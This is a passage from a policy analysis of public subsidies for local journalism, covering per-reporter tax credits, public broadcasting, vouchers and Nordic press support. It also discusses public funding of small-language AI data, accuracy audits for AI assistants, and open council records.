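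Letting officials choose which outlets get public money risks softening coverage of the government. In Argentina, where governments had wide discretion over which newspapers received their advertising, the economists Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli found that newspapers gave less front-page space to government corruption scandals in months when they received more government advertising.

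### Tax credits for reporters' wages

The most common formula in North America is a refundable tax credit for each journalist a newsroom employs. "Refundable" means that if the credit is larger than the newsroom's tax bill, the government pays the difference. The credit can therefore help the many small papers that make no profit, as well as nonprofits, which owe little tax.

The table shows how four such credits would apply to the weekly paper from the earlier example, assuming its editor and sole reporter are both employees who each earn 50,000 a year in local currency.

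| Place | Yearly credit per journalist | Weekly's credit | Main obstacle for small outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | $15,000 | $30,000 | Owners who don't pay themselves a wage don't count |
| New York | Half of wages, up to $25,000 | $50,000 | Nonprofits don't qualify |
| California | $20,000 for each of the first five, then $15,000 | $40,000 | The paper must carry media liability insurance |
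| Canada | 35% of wages, up to C$29,750 | C$35,000 | The paper needs two journalists independent of its owners |

Small differences in the rules determine whether the smallest papers get any money. Suppose the editor also owns the weekly as a sole proprietor. Illinois would pay $15,000 for the reporter and nothing for the editor, and Canada would pay nothing for either. California would still pay $40,000 if the editor worked full-time and earned at least $35,000, because its law counts sole proprietors, according to the California Franchise Tax Board's *Bill Analysis*.

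Canada has known about this problem since the credit began in 2019. J-Source reported that a government-appointed panel called the two-journalist rule "particularly problematic for smaller publications", including most newspapers serving official-language minorities and ethnic communities. The rule may stop people from claiming money for a newsroom made up of relatives, but it also excludes real family papers.

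### What Illinois has learned

Illinois has published the most about who benefits from its programme, which offers $5 million a year for five years, $4 million of it for existing jobs and $1 million for new ones. In 2025 the programme supported more than 260 jobs at 55 organisations, according to Rebuild Local News' *Supporting Local Reporting in Illinois*. Two thirds of the recipients had six or fewer journalists, and seven had only one. Limits on what each company can claim helped spread the money, and chains operating in several states received just 16% of it.

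Rebuild Local News helped design the law, so it has reason to present the law favourably. But state records from the second year show a similar pattern. Medill Local News Initiative's *A Cross Section of Illinois News Entities Get $4.3 Million from State* (2026) reports that half of the money went outside the Chicago area and 40% went to nonprofits.

Outlets that publish in languages other than English did less well. *La Raza*, a Spanish-language weekly in Chicago, was the first recipient that doesn't publish in English, and it got $10,000. Some small publishers had not heard of the credit or had nobody to work out the application. One outlet didn't apply because it couldn't tell whether a limit on political income applied to it or to the larger company that owned it.

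Newsrooms claimed only 26% of the money for new jobs in 2025, and more than two thirds remained unclaimed in July 2026. The bonus is a one-time $10,000, but the paper must pay the reporter's salary every year. A publisher who told Rebuild Local News "We're hanging on by a thread" was not going to hire on those terms. California offers a $15,000 bonus, plus a yearly credit for keeping the reporter.

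### How many jobs does a credit save?

A credit for existing jobs is easy to claim because it doesn't require a newsroom to change anything, which is also the main objection to it. California's Department of Finance opposed the state's bill because it was "likely to mainly subsidize existing activity". Its *Department of Finance Bill Analysis* (2026) points out that a newsroom that had just cut its staff from six journalists to four would still receive a credit.

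The cost per job saved depends on how many jobs would have disappeared without the money. Illinois spends about $4 million a year on some 260 existing jobs. If one in five would have disappeared, the state saves 52 jobs at about $77,000 each, roughly what it costs to employ a reporter. If only one in 20 would have disappeared, it saves 13 jobs at more than $300,000 each.

Nobody knows which figure is more accurate. Some publishers told Rebuild Local News that the credit had prevented cuts, and one expected it to be its second-largest source of income that year, but publishers who receive the credit have reason to praise it. The credit has not stopped closures in Illinois. Paddock Publications shut 13 papers in southern and central Illinois in June 2026, although more might have closed without the programme.

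The order of applications in Illinois could provide better evidence. The state pays applicants in the order they apply, and some missed out because the money for existing jobs had run out. Researchers could compare newsrooms that applied just before the money ran out with those that applied just after, and count their reporters two years later. Newsrooms that apply early may be better managed, so the researchers should also check that the two groups had similar records beforehand.

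California's credit, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law on September 30, 2026, will be a larger test. The Franchise Tax Board expects it to cost about $40 million for 2027, based on some 2,600 journalists at 600 organisations. The same law limits companies' tax deductions for executive pay, which should raise $57 million. The yearly reports it requires will list only how many newsrooms received credits and how much they got, so readers will not be able to tell from them whether California has more reporters or whether those reporters are finding out more.

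A paper that is about to close needs money quickly. New York set aside $90 million over three years in its 2024 budget, but Capitol News Illinois reported that in 2025 none of it had yet reached a newsroom. According to the New York Press Association's *Empire State Newspaper & Broadcast Media Jobs Program*, papers that applied in early 2026 must claim the credit on their 2026 tax returns. Their money will therefore arrive in 2027.

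### Weak owners and dependence on government

A credit for each reporter can also help owners who have run their papers badly. Waldman (2026), in *Written Testimony of Steven Waldman, President of Rebuild Local News*, told a US Senate committee that hedge funds and private equity firms had cut reporters at the papers they bought, while family owners, smaller chains and nonprofits tended to do better. Excluding owners by reputation would again let officials choose who gets the money. Limiting the total each company can receive is safer, and so is requiring companies to maintain their number of reporters, as Australia does for papers that take money from its fund.

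Tying public money to reporters' jobs at least gives a bad owner a reason to keep some of them. Washington state instead waived its business tax on news publishers for ten years. The Courier-Herald's *California trying to save local newsroom jobs, again* reports that this will save publishers an estimated $10 million. The tax is based on revenue, so a paper gets the full benefit even if it lays off half its newsroom.

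Canada shows how large this support can become. In 2024 its credit cost about C$71 million for just over 3,000 journalists, according to Geist (2026). The federal budget of November 2026 would keep the rate at 35% through 2028 instead of letting it fall to 25%, and would extend the credit to radio and television newsrooms. Those changes would cost C$501 million over five years. In *A government that 'gets it'* (Scire, 2026), Paul Deegan, the head of the newspaper association, calculates that the credit and Google's payments together are worth up to C$47,000 a year per journalist, more than half of a C$85,000 salary.

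Deegan acknowledges that the largest employers get the most. In *Is the Carney Government Saving Journalism, or Just the Corporations Behind It?* (CANADALAND, 2026), Peter Menzies, a former newspaper publisher and broadcasting regulator, objects that the government is making a temporary fix permanent, which he compares to leaving duct tape on a broken car. A newsroom that relies on government policy for half its wage bill also has a lot to lose from an election, even if no official ever mentions its coverage.

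Formulas don't remove politics entirely, because someone has to define a journalist and a news outlet. Canada requires newsrooms to obtain an official designation, and an independent board advises on eligibility. California and Illinois rely more on facts that a clerk can check, such as who owns the outlet, how often it publishes and how much of its audience lives in the state. Both also bar or limit political funding, to keep out partisan sites that pose as newspapers. Rebuild Local News found no complaints of political favouritism in Illinois's first year.

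### Paying for a particular reporter

A government or public broadcaster can pay for reporters to cover particular places or institutions, rather than support every newsroom job. Since 2018 the BBC's Local Democracy Reporting Service has paid local news companies to employ reporters who cover councils and other public bodies. It funds up to 165 reporters. The television licence fee pays for the BBC's wider partnership with local publishers, which costs about £8 million a year.

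This subsidy comes closest to funding the work that disappears when a paper closes. It also reduces the free-rider problem. The public has already paid the reporter's salary, and all the BBC's partners can publish the stories, so copying spreads the benefit.

But the reporters work mainly where a publisher already exists to employ them, and large chains won most of the first contracts. A chain could also lay off its own council reporter once the BBC pays for another. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need to compare total council coverage in places that did and didn't get a reporter, because counting the service's stories wouldn't show it.

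Canada's Local Journalism Initiative pays for reporters in underserved communities and shares their work in a similar way. For years its publishers couldn't be sure the money would continue. The 2026 budget would make the program permanent, with C$134 million over four years and C$41 million a year after that, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa boosts journalism tax credit by $501M, extends eligibility to broadcasters* (2026). At C$80,000 per reporter, C$41 million would pay for about 500 reporters if none went to administration.

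### Nordic press support

Norway has subsidised newspapers since 1969 and Sweden since 1971, mainly to help papers that faced a larger local rival. Norway also supports small local papers and Sámi-language newspapers. In recent years about 150 Norwegian papers have shared roughly NOK 400 million a year (about $40 million), or around $7 per resident, compared with about $1 for California's credit.

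Norway still has more than 200 newspapers for fewer than six million people, including many in very small towns. Its press subsidy probably helped, but Norwegians are also unusually willing to pay for news, so the subsidy isn't the only reason. In Sweden, the subsidised daily *Arbetet* went bankrupt in 2000 after years of heavy support. Sweden has since changed its system to give priority to places with little coverage, which fits the aim of funding news that the market doesn't provide.

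Neither country's long experience suggests that subsidising newspapers by a neutral formula must turn them into government mouthpieces. But both countries have strong legal protection for the press and a long-standing consensus in favour of the subsidy, and another country can't acquire these by copying the formula.

### Grants and vouchers

Grants can reach outlets that tax rules miss, but someone has to choose the recipients. In November 2026 a California programme awarded $18.75 million to 214 news organisations, an average of about $88,000 each. More than 60% had fewer than ten staff, and together the 214 report in over 20 languages. The state let a private foundation choose them, with advice from people in the news industry. But Governor Newsom used the announcement to attack President Trump's treatment of the press, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for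 214 California Newsrooms* (2026). Readers who dislike Newsom might trust the recipients less because of this, even though he didn't choose them.

Vouchers would instead give each adult a small sum of public money to pass on to a local news outlet of their choice. In 2023, members of the District of Columbia's council proposed setting aside 0.1% of the city's budget for such a scheme. Vouchers would avoid advertising's bias toward richer readers, because every adult's voucher would be worth the same.

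The difficulty with vouchers is getting people to use them. Seattle has given residents vouchers for local election campaigns since 2017, and fewer than one in ten used them in the first few elections. Suppose each of the 3,000 adults in a town of 4,000 gets a $25 voucher for local news. The local paper would receive $75,000, almost enough for a reporter, if everyone gave it their voucher, but only $7,500 if one in ten did. Canada tried a weaker version, a tax credit of up to C$75 a year for digital news subscriptions, which was worth nothing to people who owed no tax. It let the credit expire after 2024.

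### Public broadcasting in rural America

In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed most of its money on to local radio and television stations. In January 2026 the corporation's board voted to dissolve it.

Large city stations got a small part of their income from these grants and could ask wealthy listeners for more. Some rural stations depended on them. KYUK in Bethel, Alaska, which broadcasts in English and Yup'ik to villages with no road to the rest of the state, got about 70% of its income from the corporation. Foundations created an emergency fund, but it was much smaller than the grants it replaced.

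The corporation existed to keep politicians away from programming, and it distributed most of its money by formula. These arrangements protected individual stations from officials who disliked a particular story, but they couldn't stop Congress from ending the whole system after the president accused public broadcasters of bias. A fund with its own source of income, such as the BBC's licence fee, is harder to cancel in a single vote.

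States have begun to replace a little of the federal grant money. California's credit explicitly covers nonprofit stations that used to receive those grants. At least one public university in Illinois concluded that its station couldn't claim that state's credit because the station is part of the state government.

### Lowering the cost of a small language

Public money can do more for a small language than for a small town, because text and recordings remain useful once collected, while a town needs new reporting every week. In the earlier example, adapting a model to a language with 200,000 speakers cost a company $2 million a year, or $50 per user. If a government provided the text, speech and tests that made up $1.5 million of that, the company would pay $12.50 per user. Every other company could use the same material, so the public would pay once for work that five companies might each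 have done.

Public-service broadcasters help as well. Their archives hold thousands of hours of natural speech, some of it with subtitles that developers can use to train software to match sound to words. Their newsrooms also publish new pages that an assistant can retrieve.

Iceland has gone furthest with this approach. In 2019 its government began a five-year programme to build open language resources, including a very large text collection and recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it announced a partnership with Iceland in which about 40 volunteers rated and corrected the model's answers in Icelandic. Miðeind, the Icelandic company that led the work, had earlier tried to train GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. Human feedback showed promise with far fewer examples, though GPT-4 still made mistakes in Icelandic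 grammar.

A country of 400,000 people got OpenAI's attention partly because its government was organised and had something to offer. Speakers of other small languages can't count on the same treatment, and OpenAI decides what to do with the improvements. A public model gives a country more control. In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model anyone can download, inspect and adapt. About 40% of its training text was in languages other than English, including Romansh, which has roughly 60,000 speakers. In the developers' tests, the larger version translated from German into Romansh better than Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of similar size.

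Apertus is much weaker overall than the leading commercial assistants, which most Swiss people will probably keep using. Its more lasting benefit may be its documented data and methods, which other developers can reuse.

### Who controls the recordings?

Making data free to everyone lowers costs the most, but the people who provided it may not want that. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading sentences in te reo Māori. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that, by its own account, transcribes the language with 92% accuracy.

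Te Hiku refused offers from companies that wanted the recordings. It holds the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which allows the data to be used only for projects that benefit Māori. Many older speakers had been punished at school for using the language, and Te Hiku argued that outsiders shouldn't now profit by selling it back to them. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model whose training data included more than 1,300 hours of te reo Māori. Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had not explained where the recordings came from or what right it had to use them.

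A company that can't use Te Hiku's recordings may serve Māori speakers worse or gather poorer data elsewhere. But people gave their voices to an organisation they trusted, and fewer might have done so for an overseas company. A government that funds such collections could let each community choose its licence. It could also pay separately for open test questions, so that anyone can check how well an assistant works without owning the recordings.

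### Should assistants have a duty to serve everyone?

Post and telephone companies have long had universal-service duties. A letter posted in London costs the same to send to a Scottish island as across the city. In the United States, telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service in expensive rural areas. No comparable law requires an AI assistant to answer questions about every town equally well.

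Copying the postal rule would achieve little, since assistants already reach most small towns. The telephone fund is a better model. A levy on AI companies' revenue could pay for reporting or language work wherever the cost per person is highest, and a company couldn't avoid the levy by serving fewer small places. Universal service depends on continuing political support. Denmark dropped the duty to deliver letters nationwide, and its former postal monopoly delivered its last letter at the end of 2025.

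A duty to publish accuracy figures for AI assistants would be cheaper. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes the largest online platforms report how accurate their automated content moderation is in each official EU language. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models, but not to publish how often the models correctly answer local questions in Lithuanian or about rural Spain.

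A regulator could ask each assistant the same 20 questions about 100 randomly chosen towns, have local people check the answers, and publish the results by language and size of town. It should count omissions as well as errors, and keep the questions secret until the test is over so that companies can't prepare. Native speakers would need to write the questions, given what happened to Icelandic tests that software translated. Bad results might embarrass a company into fixing a weak search index.

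Costly duties could make companies leave small markets. Suppose a company's assistant has 40,000 users in a small language and earns $10 a year from each after running costs, or $400,000 in total. The company would still make money after paying for a $50,000 test, but it would lose money if it had to spend $2 million a year to match the assistant's English accuracy. Meta's removal of news in Canada shows that companies do sometimes withdraw services. Requirements should therefore be light in the smallest markets, or come with money from a shared fund.

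### Giving local sources prominence

Governments could also require assistants to show local journalism when it exists. Britain's Media Act 2024 sets a close precedent for radio. It requires major voice assistants to play a licensed station, including a local one, when a listener asks for it, and bars them from charging the station. Extending this rule to written answers remains a proposal.

A duty to include local news in answers would be harder to apply than a duty to play radio stations on request. Someone who asks for a station has already chosen the source, but someone who asks about a rubbish contract hasn't, so the law would have to define a local news source. Officials shouldn't keep a list of trusted papers, but they could use tests like California's, such as whether an outlet discloses its owner, has a corrections policy and is free from control by a political committee. The rule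 would do most good in towns where ChatGPT now cites the council but not the local paper. It would bring the paper little money, since few people open the links.

### Opening council records

Better public records would help even where no local newspaper survives. Many councils post minutes as scanned images or publish decisions without the supporting documents. England's transparency code already requires councils to publish their spending above £500 and details of larger contracts. A 2024 US rule on disability access requires state and local governments to make their web documents work with screen readers, with more time for small governments. Assistants can usually read files that work with screen readers.

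Neither rule covers everything a resident might want. A stronger law could require each council to post its agendas, recorded votes, bids and contracts as searchable text within a few days. In the earlier rubbish contract example, an assistant could then have found the 25% price rise and the two withdrawn bids without waiting for a newspaper to report them. A reporter would still have had to call the losing bidder to learn about its complaint.

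Small councils would need help with the work, and a state could provide one system for all of them far more cheaply than each could buy its own. Officials might respond to a general duty to be open by writing less down. A duty to record particular facts, such as the number of bidders and the previous price, would be harder to evade.
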